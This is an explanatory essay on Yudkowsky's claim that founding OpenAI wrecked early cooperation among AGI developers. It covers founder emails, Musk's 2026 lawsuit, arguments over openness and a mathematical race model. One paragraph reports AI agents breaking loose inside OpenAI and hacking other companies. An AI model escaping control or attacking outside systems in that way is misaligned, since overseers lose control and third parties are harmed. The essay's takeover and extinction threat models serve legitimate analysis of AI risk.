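# Yudkowsky's claim that founding OpenAI started the race to AGI

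## What did Yudkowsky say about the founding of OpenAI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and decision theorist who helped found the field of AI alignment, the study of how to make an AI system pursue what its makers intend. According to Time, he set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) in 2000 and in 2009 the community blog LessWrong, where he has published hundreds of articles on the dangers of AI.

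Yudkowsky's warnings concern AI far more capable than a chatbot. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans, and humanity as a whole, at essentially every intellectual task. Yudkowsky holds that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and that the first one will therefore probably kill everyone, whoever builds it. This is why he is interested in how developers behave towards one another. In a race, they give up caution for speed because they fear that a rival will get there first. They could instead coordinate by agreeing, tacitly or formally, to share safety information, hold back or slow down together.

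In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory whose stated aim was to build AGI. In December 2015 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, launched OpenAI with a group of researchers. Musk and Altman co-chaired the nonprofit. The founders presented it as an alternative to Google DeepMind, according to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026). They also promised openness, which here means publishing AI research, code or trained models so that anyone can use them. Musk stepped down as co-chair in February 2018, according to OpenAI's timeline.

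### His statements from 2021 to 2026

In October 2021 Yudkowsky joined a Twitter argument about the social status of billionaires and how much credit Musk deserved for his companies. He wrote that the launch of OpenAI had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He said the launch had replaced a "nascent spirit of cooperation" with the question of which monkey gets the poison banana, a metaphor for people fighting over something that will kill whoever wins it.

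He then extended this judgment from Musk to everybody who took part in the launch. He wrote that none of them had done anything else of relative importance, and that the net effect of each life was a share in the harm OpenAI had done, "plus a rounding error". One objection at the time was that this ranks the founding of a single company above private spaceflight and self-driving cars. On Yudkowsky's premises, it does. If an event lowers the chance that about eight billion people survive by one percentage point, the expected loss is 80 million lives, before counting future generations, which is more than any rocket company could make up for. Anyone who rejects the ranking has to reject either the premise about survival or the claim that OpenAI changed the odds.

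Some readers suspected him of exaggerating for effect, while others took the thread as a plain statement of his view. His later statements support the second reading. Even so, "trashed" did not mean that he had given up on coordination entirely. In a discussion that same autumn, he said that some of the top people at DeepMind and at Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had started that year, would "rather coordinate than destroy the world". He was pessimistic about what would happen once the technology had spread beyond those companies.

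He told the story at more length in February 2023 on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. One of the hosts, Ryan Sean Adams, asked why he sounded more hopeless than in earlier interviews. Yudkowsky answered by describing a conference about the risk of AI disaster that Musk had attended. He had thought that this might be the moment "when the powerful people notice". Instead, he said, the conference led to OpenAI, which he called "fairly nearly the worst possible way of doing anything".

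His reason was that the founders worried about a secretive elite getting hold of AI, when the real problem, in his view, was that nobody knew how to build it safely. He expected any workable alignment technique to depend on running the AI under careful limits, which anyone with a copy of the system could remove. Musk had once said that with artificial intelligence "we are summoning the demon" (Pastis, 2023), and Yudkowsky said Musk was now proposing to put a summoning circle in every household.

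Yudkowsky also said that Musk's friends had been calling him a Luddite for worrying about AI, and that he chose a course that sounded like openness and faster technology to make them stop. Yudkowsky gave no evidence for this motive, and Musk has given a different account. Testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026, Musk traced the laboratory to an insult from another friend, Google co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours his own species (Fortune, 2026). Both accounts begin with an insult, but in Yudkowsky's, Musk wants to look less afraid of AI, while in Musk's own he is afraid of who controls it. Neither man is disinterested, and the motive matters less to Yudkowsky's argument than the time he spent on it might suggest.

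Yudkowsky recalled that his reaction in 2015 was "So this is what humanity will elect to do". He said he then cried late at night and worked for years until he had run out of things to try. Earlier in the same episode, he said that alarm bells had gone off for him in 2015, when it became obvious "how it was going to go down".

Yudkowsky made the third statement in October 2025 on The Ezra Klein Show, the New York Times podcast, where he was discussing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Nate Soares of MIRI. Big Think quotes him as saying that he realised on the day OpenAI launched "that humanity probably wasn't going to survive this". The quotation is second-hand, but it closely matches what he had told Bankless.

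Separately, he has criticised how OpenAI's managers run it. Windows Central's *Experts are warning of AI's existential risks* quotes him calling its management "noticeably worse than the pack", though he added that the law should treat every AI laboratory the same way. In a September 2026 post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (subtitled *One Year Closer*), Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares) and Sabien (2026) recounted how AI agents had broken loose inside OpenAI that May and had begun hacking other companies by July. All of this could be true even if the launch in 2015 did no special damage.

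### Did OpenAI come out of a conference?

On Bankless, Yudkowsky did not name the conference. It was probably the January 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Musk attended that meeting, and its subject and year fit Yudkowsky's account. The sequence of events also fits, since the *Timeline of AI safety* places the institute's start in 2014, when Musk began to draw attention to AI safety, and OpenAI's in 2015.

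"Came out of" is much looser as an account of cause. After Puerto Rico, Musk first gave the institute $10 million for AI safety research, which is close to what Yudkowsky had been hoping for. Musk's lawsuit later made many of the OpenAI founders' emails public. The collection in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* begins on 25 May 2015, more than four months after the meeting, with Altman suggesting to Musk that if AI was coming anyway, someone other than Google should build it first.

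Altman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that one of the dinners before OpenAI's founding had become legendary, but that there were many that year, particularly in the summer, and that Musk attended a good number of them. The guests at one in Menlo Park included Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who became co-founders, and Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano, who all went on to do safety research at OpenAI. Nobody from MIRI was there. Greenspun (2023), in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, writes that the decision to start OpenAI was made at a small dinner in Palo Alto, in response to Google's growing dominance of the field.

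The Puerto Rico conference could still have contributed to the founding of OpenAI. Musk may well have left it more worried and readier to act. But the founders' own accounts focus on Google, and a laboratory meant to counter Google could have come about without any conference on AI risk.

A broader version of the claim is better supported. OpenAI grew out of alarm about AI, and Yudkowsky had done as much as anyone to raise that alarm. Alton notes in *The end is nigh* that Altman credited Yudkowsky as "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, and that Yudkowsky had earlier helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. If the founding of OpenAI was a disaster, Yudkowsky's own warnings helped bring it about. That is awkward for him, but it isn't evidence that he is wrong.

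### What he claimed and what others made of it

Retellings mostly make Yudkowsky's statements stronger. Quotewise, a collection of quotations, quotes him as calling OpenAI "basically the worst possible way of doing anything", but a corrected transcript of the podcast has "fairly nearly" instead of "basically". The change may come from one of the early transcripts, which contained many errors. Quotewise also leaves out what he said a minute or so later, when he began to call the plan the worst and then corrected himself to "maybe not the literal, actual worst possible strategy, but so very far pessimal" (pessimal is the opposite of optimal). Big Think introduces the Klein quotation by saying, in its writer's words, that for Yudkowsky "the world ended" on the day of the launch. Yudkowsky's own sentence includes "probably" and describes a change in what he expected.

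Other versions change the substance of what he said. One forum commenter remembered him as saying that everyone had been getting along until Musk blew it all up, though Yudkowsky had called the spirit of cooperation only "nascent". Another wrote that Musk had been determined to act before talking to anyone, and a third person corrected this by pointing out the dinner in Menlo Park. A widely read post from late 2021 applied his verdict to the whole AI safety movement, on the grounds that its warnings had drawn people into building AI, but his own sentence covered only those involved in the launch.

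The word "race" appears neither in the Bankless passage nor in the lines that people usually quote from Yudkowsky's Twitter thread. The closest phrase is his mocking summary of the founders' attitude on Bankless, "Let's accelerate everything!" Musk has since been more direct. In July 2026 he told the editor of The Economist that the founding of OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had unintentionally sped up the race he had hoped to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). That is still a weaker claim than saying OpenAI started the race. "OpenAI started the race to AGI" is a fair shorthand for where Yudkowsky's argument leads, but he described the founding as the loss of something that had barely begun.

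His argument also conflates claims that need different evidence. The first is the historical claim that some cooperation existed among the people building advanced AI before December 2015 and that OpenAI's launch destroyed it. The charge against OpenAI depends almost entirely on this claim, yet he has said very little about it. In the lines quoted from the 2021 thread, he does not identify who was cooperating or on what, and when he retold the story on Bankless, he did not mention cooperation between laboratories. There he mourned the hope that powerful people would start to take the danger seriously.

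Yudkowsky's objection to openness is about strategy and does not depend on whether OpenAI started the race. Giving out powerful AI could be a terrible plan even if DeepMind and everyone else had been competing fiercely since 2010. OpenAI could also have ruined a promising peace among AI developers without publishing anything, simply by being a second well-funded laboratory with the same goal.

Yudkowsky's remaining claim is that the episode showed how humanity would respond to the danger. He said on Bankless, "We will not rise above", and he made the same point in the Klein interview. This is hard to reconcile with his charge that the launch ruined humanity's chances, because an event can reveal bad odds without making them worse. If Musk's choice was typical of what rich and worried people do when they learn about AI risk, somebody else would probably have made a similar one, and stopping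 OpenAI would have caused a delay at best. If the choice was peculiar to Musk, the launch could have done all the damage Yudkowsky says it did, but it would then be poor evidence of how humanity responds.

He could reply that it was a bit of both. On Bankless he described Musk as "one of the relatively more technical powerful people" who might have noticed the problem. Perhaps Musk was the best chance available, and his choice both ended that chance and showed how small it had been. That position is coherent, but it commits Yudkowsky to the view that if nobody had founded OpenAI, there would have been some real prospect of Musk, or the people around him, doing something better.

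## Why did the founders start OpenAI, and was openness a safe answer?

In the earliest email in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, dated 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world and the researchers would earn what they might at a start-up. Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation".

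Even if nobody could have stopped AI, one more project could still do harm, because a new laboratory can change how many groups are competing and how quickly they move. Altman mentioned neither effect in his email. He compared a future in which Google builds AI first with one in which a nonprofit does, as if everything else would stay the same.

A month later he described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it to empower individuals, which he called the "distributed version of the future" and thought the safest. He suggested that five people govern the technology: himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. The five would decide whenever it wasn't obvious what would be good for the world. Musk answered, "Agree on all". The plan was meant to keep AGI out of the hands of a few people, but it initially put five people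 in charge, and the founders never fully resolved that tension.

Musk's account of why he feared Google comes mostly from his testimony in April 2026, when he described the quarrel in which Larry Page called him a "specieist". Musk said that Page had predicted a utopia (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). When Musk asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page said that would be fine so long as AI survived, according to Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026). Musk told the court that the opposite of Google would be "an open-source nonprofit". He said that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time, and that there was "no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

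This is one side of a private conversation, which Musk retold eleven years later in a lawsuit that depended on why he had founded OpenAI. The emails from 2015 and early 2016 do not mention the insult, but they clearly show the fear. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be really bad news if a company with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won. He guessed that DeepMind's chance of succeeding would probably pass 10% within two or three years.

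Musk and Altman did consult people who understood the technical danger, some of them at the dinner in Menlo Park. Musk testified that he had "many dinners with many people talking about AI safety" in 2015 (Robertson, 2026). But the Menlo Park dinner was about starting a laboratory. Most of the guests were people who might want to work there, and nobody from MIRI attended, so it was a poor place to find out whether the idea was a mistake.

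Brockman hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as "a neutral group" and shift the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any one company. But by the launch, Altman and Musk already saw DeepMind as a rival. On the morning of 11 December, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI massive counteroffers "to try to kill it". That afternoon Musk wrote to the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin".

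In public, the founders talked about spreading AI widely. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible. Levy asked whether this would also empower "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most humans are good and together can contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He feared a single overwhelmingly powerful AI with nothing to counteract it. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reprinted the exchange in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which he posted on Slate Star Codex six days after OpenAI's launch. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) quotes Musk's remark as one of OpenAI's stated motives.

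### Did Musk choose openness to sound less afraid?

Some of the record supports Yudkowsky's story that Musk wanted his friends to stop calling him a Luddite. People did mock Musk's fears. Mark Zuckerberg had called them "hysterical", and in April 2016 the New York Times asked Musk for his reaction. The founders also thought hard about how openness would sound. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was "to attract top talent", and a few weeks later Sutskever defended sharing everything in the short term "for recruitment purposes". Bostrom explains that able young researchers want to publish because it builds their reputations, so a laboratory that wants to hire them has a reason to be open even if it cares nothing for the public good.

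But the people they were trying to impress were researchers, and nothing in these emails suggests that they were thinking of Musk's friends. Musk's answer about Zuckerberg is also hard to reconcile with the Luddite story. He repeated his fears instead of playing them down, saying that powerful technologies are double-edged and that it was wise to approach AI with caution and keep any one company or person from controlling it. "That is why we created OpenAI," he wrote.

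Musk testified that OpenAI was his idea and that he would have created an open-source nonprofit "with or without" Altman or Brockman (TechYes, *Musk says he would have created something like OpenAI on his own*, 2026). In the emails, Altman proposes it and Musk gives a lukewarm reply, though the two may well have talked before. If Altman did start it, teasing from Musk's friends could at most explain why Musk joined. Yudkowsky may know something about Musk's social life that the emails don't record, but judging by the documents, fear of Google explains far more than the teasing does.

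### The case against giving everyone powerful AI

Altman's answer about Dr. Evil assumes that whoever has a powerful AI can control it. Alexander instead supposes that nobody yet knows how to make such a system do what its makers intend. A careful team under "Dr. Good" would spend years testing before switching anything on, while a careless team under "Dr. Amoral" would skip the tests and move faster. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would see the danger and join Dr. Good, leaving Dr. Amoral without the talent to make progress. But if Dr. Good published each discovery as he made it, Dr. Amoral could download the plans and run them without that talent, while Dr. Good was still testing. The speed of AI development would then depend on the most careless person with a big enough computer.

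Publishing the system only once it is safe doesn't solve the problem either. As Yudkowsky argued on Bankless, anyone with a copy can remove the limits that made it safe. And a million AIs won't keep one another in check, as Altman hoped they would, if none of their owners can control them.

Openness is therefore a bet that AI will improve slowly and be easy to control. Under those conditions the main danger is a monopolist, and Alexander agreed that this is where OpenAI's approach made the most sense. If AI is hard to control, or if there is a "hard takeoff" (a jump from feeble to superhuman AI within weeks or months), openness turns out very badly. There would be little time between the first useful AI and the point at which nobody controls any AI, so it would hardly matter who had been given a copy.

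Alexander also doubted that openness would bring much benefit. Governments can break up or regulate a company that grows too strong. A company could overpower a government only if its AI improved too quickly for the government to react, and that is the same fast takeoff in which publishing the research is most dangerous. This is the best argument in the essay, because it counts against openness in the founders' own worst case. He is less convincing about slower kinds of domination. He says "Fine" to the prospect of Google taking over the world, because he thinks extinction would be far worse. Someone who thinks extinction unlikely and tyranny quite likely could reasonably disagree.

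*A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Alexander, rejects the fast takeoff. It argues that intelligence depends on knowledge as well as computing power, and that gaining knowledge takes time because it requires contact with the world. Governments could therefore find and stop a Dr Amoral, whose machines would use too many resources to hide. The argument against a fast takeoff has held up fairly well so far. AI has improved very quickly, but several companies have stayed close together, and in July 2026 Musk said that a new Chinese model was getting quite close to Anthropic's best public one. The argument about detection has been less useful, because the leading companies build their systems in public view and were never hard to find.

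Bostrom was more cautious than either. He used "openness" to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas, though he stressed that a laboratory can also be open about its data, safety methods, capabilities or goals. He thought openness about safety methods and goals was plausibly good, but worried that openness about code and science would shrink the leader's head start. A laboratory a year ahead of its nearest rival can spend most of that year on safety and still finish first. If it publishes everything as it goes, its lead shrinks towards nothing, and any precaution that takes time may make it lose the race.

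He did not conclude that openness was a mistake overall. He thought it might make a monopoly less likely and that its effects in the short and medium term were mostly good. He also noted that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online. This matters for the charge against OpenAI because publishing research was the custom of the field in 2015. Chatham House notes that the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, came from Google engineers who shared it openly. OpenAI's early openness added to the large amount of research that others were already sharing.

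### The founders' reply

The objection reached the founders within weeks. On 2 January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is blacked out in the published emails, wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might increase the risk to the world, and linked to Alexander's essay. Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, and Sutskever answered within the hour.

His reply opens, "The article is concerned with a hard takeoff scenario", so he was answering the essay directly. He fairly summarised its argument that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous, with an overwhelming amount of hardware, to build the unsafe one. He then conceded much of it, writing that it would make sense "to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should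 benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

The founders had never privately planned to publish everything regardless of the danger. In June 2015 Altman wrote of an ongoing conversation about what to open-source. That November he told Musk that the bylaws required the board's consent before OpenAI could release technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Yet in December he told Levy that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone". Critics who took that at face value, such as Alexander, were objecting to a policy that the founders had described to the press but did not fully hold. By March 2016 Brockman had drafted a more guarded answer for a fact-checker at Wired, saying that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately.

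Sutskever's answer partly meets the objection, and Alexander had hoped that OpenAI would have a process for deciding which results to hold back. But OpenAI would have to recognize when to stop sharing, and in a hard takeoff it would get very little warning. The answer also seriously weakens the founders' own case. They wanted AI in many hands so that no single owner could dominate. If OpenAI stops sharing just as AI becomes powerful, the public won't have the AI that matters most and will have to trust OpenAI's directors instead of Google's. That leaves the founders with the argument in Altman's first email, that somebody other than Google should get there first.

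The need for money pushed OpenAI in the same direction. OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars' worth of computing power to build AGI. That July, Sutskever wrote that the laboratory needed to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", which is very different from Altman's idea of many AIs checking one another. The cost of hardware also weakens Alexander's story somewhat, because Dr Amoral can't do much with published ideas if he can't afford the machines. But running a finished model costs far less than training it, so publishing the model itself still spreads the danger.

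OpenAI has become less open, much as Sutskever said it would. In 2019 it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for about nine months for fear of misuse. The next year it offered GPT-3 through an online service that it controlled. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training method, citing competition as well as safety. In 2025 OpenAI released two models that anyone can download, but it has not done the same with its strongest models.

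Yudkowsky's image of a summoning circle in every household therefore fits what the founders promised better than what OpenAI did. Other developers do publish advanced models, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports wide differences in their safety practices and no common standard for when to release a model openly. It recommends basing that decision on a rigorous assessment of the risks, which was roughly the aim of Altman's bylaws. The objection to publishing dangerous systems still looks right to the extent that nobody can make them safe. But if founding OpenAI did the damage Yudkowsky claims, most of it must have come from something other than publishing such systems.

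### How the founders judge it now

Musk has regretted several things about OpenAI. In May 2023 he told CNBC that he was a "huge idiot" for letting go of it, according to *Elon Musk has regrets about ChatGPT* (Berger, 2023). He was regretting the loss of the company, which has no bearing on whether he should have started it.

In 2024 Musk sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The case came to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Musk testified that AI might end up "killing us all" if people out to profit from it were in charge, but he later admitted that his own AI company, xAI, is for-profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found it "ironic" that he was building a company in the same field despite the risks. OpenAI's lawyer attributed the lawsuit to "sour grapes" after Musk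 lost a power struggle.

Parts of Musk's testimony are hard to reconcile with his old emails. He told the court that "open" stood for open source, but he had replied "Yup" when Sutskever told him it meant something else. He said he had specifically chosen not to start OpenAI as a for-profit, but in November 2015 he had written that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better.

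The testimony that best supports Yudkowsky's argument came from Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who described a question-and-answer session Musk held with the staff before leaving in 2018. Achiam said that Musk was worried about DeepMind reaching AGI first and seemed to want to "race towards AGI", which struck Achiam as "obviously unsafe and reckless" (Field and Lopatto, 2026). Musk was suing Achiam's employer at the time of the testimony, but the account fits Musk's emails from 2016, in which he called for "a high sense of urgency".

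In May, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Fortune, 2026), and they were not asked whether founding it was a good idea. Musk has said he will appeal, The News International reports.

OpenAI has expressed no comparable regret about its founding. In December 2024 it wrote that a nonprofit had seemed the right path at first but that it had to change its structure to raise enough capital. It added that America must remain the global leader in AI and that Musk should be competing in the marketplace, whereas in 2015 Brockman had wanted to stop people talking about which group would win.

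Musk came closest to Yudkowsky's view in July 2026. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he said that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which then had "more or less a monopoly on AI", and that Anthropic had later split off from it and become the leader. "It seems like my actions have really accelerated AI," he said, "which wasn't really my intention". (*Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript of a shorter version, gives this passage to the interviewer by mistake.)

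This is a real concession, and an awkward one for a co-founder who had spent the spring telling a jury that OpenAI was a good idea other people had spoiled. In the interview, he attributed the acceleration to his own decision and to the departure of people he praised as well-intentioned. But he didn't say that he had destroyed any cooperation or that openness had been the error, and he still complained that OpenAI had become closed source.

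He took back part of the admission almost at once, saying that "all roads lead to acceleration of AI" and that one could be sad about it or join in. If all roads do lead there, founding OpenAI made less difference than he had just said. That view is convenient for him now that he runs his own AI company, and The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* makes a similar point about his decision to look on the bright side. The view is also very close to what Altman told him in May 2015.

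## How could one new laboratory have ruined the chance of cooperation?

If publishing dangerous systems did little of the damage, the likelier culprit is OpenAI's rivalry with DeepMind. The argument runs like this:

1. A laboratory with a clear lead can afford to slow down when its systems become dangerous, because nobody will overtake it while it checks its work.
2. A second laboratory with the same goal takes away that assurance. Each has to worry that the other will finish first and be less careful.
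3. Each therefore spends less time on safety than it would have spent alone, and each hurries more when it sees the other hurrying.
4. Their successes bring publicity and money, which attract more laboratories, and any agreement to slow down then needs more signatures.

Yudkowsky has mostly left it to others to explain how a new laboratory could have ruined the chance of cooperation. The argument isn't specific to OpenAI. One participant in the 2021 discussion of his Twitter thread pointed out that it would have been about as bad if OpenAI had come first and Musk had then founded DeepMind.

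### A model of the race

Two years before OpenAI was founded, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expressed much of this argument mathematically. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but when µ is small, a team can greatly improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions.

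The last parameter is enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds a rival winning. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe, working AI is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), where no team can do better by changing its own safety level (a Nash equilibrium). The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

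A team on its own gains nothing by skipping precautions, so it takes all of them. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. The table gives the chance of disaster at µ = 1 for different numbers of teams.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability, e = 1 | Everyone knows every team's capability, e = 1 | Nobody knows any team's capability, e = 0.5 |
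|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 33% |
| 4 | 75% | 80% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% |

In the first column, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, which gives each a 25% chance of building a successful AI. If both took full precautions, each would have a 50% chance. Both would prefer that, but either could then gain by being slightly less careful than the other, so they need an agreement that each can trust.

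In this model, the second team does most of the harm, raising the chance of disaster from zero to 50%, while the fifth adds only five percentage points. By that reasoning, founding OpenAI was very harmful if DeepMind was otherwise alone, and mattered much less if DeepMind already had serious rivals.

Enmity between teams (e) matters as much as the number of teams. When e falls from 1 to 0.5, two teams that don't know their capabilities stop cutting corners on safety altogether. Yudkowsky's "nascent spirit of cooperation" would correspond to a low value of e. OpenAI could have done harm by adding another team, by increasing enmity, or both.

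When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader takes less care when its lead is smaller. Its safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead accepts a 50% chance of disaster, and one that is 0.25 ahead accepts 75%. This case probably describes DeepMind and OpenAI best, since they watched each other closely. It also supports a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues, that teams are safest when they know least about everybody's capabilities.

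Adding teams doesn't always increase the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams but only about 1.3% with five. This exception helps the case for OpenAI's founders only if skill mattered far more than haste, and Musk's calls for urgency suggest that they didn't think it did.

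Nobody knows the real values of µ or e, so the percentages can't serve as forecasts. The model also has a fixed number of teams, so it can't show one laboratory's success attracting others. A commenter on *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, suggested adding a government regulator. Another comment there was that an AI may have to be safe in some respects to be useful. If so, safety and speed conflict less than the model assumes.

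For Yudkowsky, the model's most important omission is the possibility that full precautions fail. He thinks they would not always work, so even a lone, unhurried DeepMind might have killed everyone. For his charge to hold, a lone leader would have had to wait, perhaps for many years, until somebody found out how to build AGI safely.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that AI development is an "arms race", because going fast is not clearly good even for the person doing it. She compares the developers to chess champions playing aggressively when there may be no tournament. But people who wrongly believe they are in a race still hurry, so her point doesn't clear OpenAI of blame. If she is right, its founders made a worse mistake than the model suggests, because the contest they joined might not have been worth winning.

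### Who else blamed OpenAI?

Ben Hoffman, a blogger who knew several people in AI safety, made the case publicly more than four years before Yudkowsky's thread. He argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (Hoffman, 2017) that a credible competitor made DeepMind more dangerous, however dangerous it might have been on its own.

He also described how the fear spreads. A team worried that its rival will release something dangerous may skip some safety work to get there first. The rival trusts itself more than it trusts the first team, so it rushes too when it sees them rushing. This can happen even when both mean well. Hoffman thought this mattered most in a fast takeoff, when there would be no second try.

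Yudkowsky thought OpenAI was more likely to do harm by drawing money and attention away from alignment than by starting a race. In his view, neither laboratory was probably working on anything close to superintelligence. The Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, had just given OpenAI more than it had recently given MIRI and three other safety groups combined. OpenAI's research turned out to matter far more than he expected, which makes his argument about racing the more important of the two.

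Hoffman said he had asked many people who worried about AI risk what they thought of OpenAI. They often tried to make the best case for it, but he found nobody who would say, as their own opinion, that OpenAI as conceived had been a good idea. He was asking people in his own circle, though, and some safety researchers he admired had gone to work at OpenAI, including his former housemate Paul Christiano.

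In the 2021 discussion, a sceptic asked what concrete difference OpenAI had made, and another participant said it had done harm in three ways. First, it had strengthened the expectation that researchers should publish everything, which would make it harder for a laboratory to be cautious later. Second, it had increased the number of world-leading AGI laboratories from one to two, which made coordination harder. Third, it had made public its GPT technology and its work on scaling laws, the regular pattern in which language models improve with more data and computing power. These disclosures had shown other companies how to build such systems and that they could be profitable.

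The same person conceded that more laboratories would plausibly have appeared before the dangerous stage anyway, and that the GPT discoveries would presumably have come out eventually, which leaves a claim about timing. Another participant argued that openness could calm a race because a laboratory that knows exactly what its rivals have can risk pausing, much as inspections allowed the United States and Russia to cut their nuclear arsenals. The reply was that the leading laboratories could share such information with one another without giving it to everyone else. That seems right, but they would have to trust one another first, and OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind from the start.

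The best-known statement of the charge after Yudkowsky's is Scott Alexander's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), a response to OpenAI's February 2023 statement on how it would handle AGI safely. Alexander compared the statement to an oil company's promise to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. He wrote that people worried about alignment in the early 2010s had wanted above all to avoid a race. Their plan was to let DeepMind, the first big AI company, go slowly, get everything right and avoid hype. Then, he wrote, Musk founded OpenAI and "murdered that plan, mutilated the corpse, and danced on its grave".

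Alexander adds time, which the mathematical model leaves out. He argues that even a harmless chatbot "burns timeline" if it brings superintelligence closer before researchers know how to control it. The forecasting site Metaculus had moved its estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which would leave those researchers eight years instead of twenty. He thought the forecasters had probably overreacted, and OpenAI can't be responsible for the whole change, but it illustrates his concern about losing research time.

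He also gave the best reply he could imagine from OpenAI, which was that careful people with a two-year lead should go as fast as possible now and slow down near the end. They could use the two extra years for safety research whenever they liked, and that research would be worth more later, with more advanced AI to study. Alexander answered that nobody keeps a lead for long. OpenAI had caught up with DeepMind, and within months of OpenAI's successes, several companies had comparable language models and small start-ups had comparable image generators.

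This is a good answer to OpenAI, but it also weakens the plan whose destruction he lamented. If leads vanish that quickly, DeepMind might have lost its lead too, and letting DeepMind go slowly would have worked only until someone else caught up. Alexander could say that leads vanished because OpenAI had taught everyone to race and publish. That may be part of the explanation, though Google and others were publishing their research before OpenAI opened.

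### What cooperation was there in 2015?

Alexander's phrase "all the alignment people" also raises the question of whose plan it was. One reader of his essay objected that the chip-makers, the big technology companies and the universities had never been trying to avoid a race, and that few of them had heard of alignment. A hope shared by a small group of worried people has some value, particularly if they know the head of the leading laboratory, but it could not commit anyone else to avoiding a race.

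The chance of cooperation had some basis beyond hope, but not much. After the Puerto Rico meeting in January 2015, DeepMind's founders and Musk signed the same open letter, which called for research into making AI robust and beneficial. This was a sign of goodwill between people who would soon be competitors. But the letter contained no request to slow down, share safety results or refrain from starting a new laboratory, so founding OpenAI broke no promise made in it.

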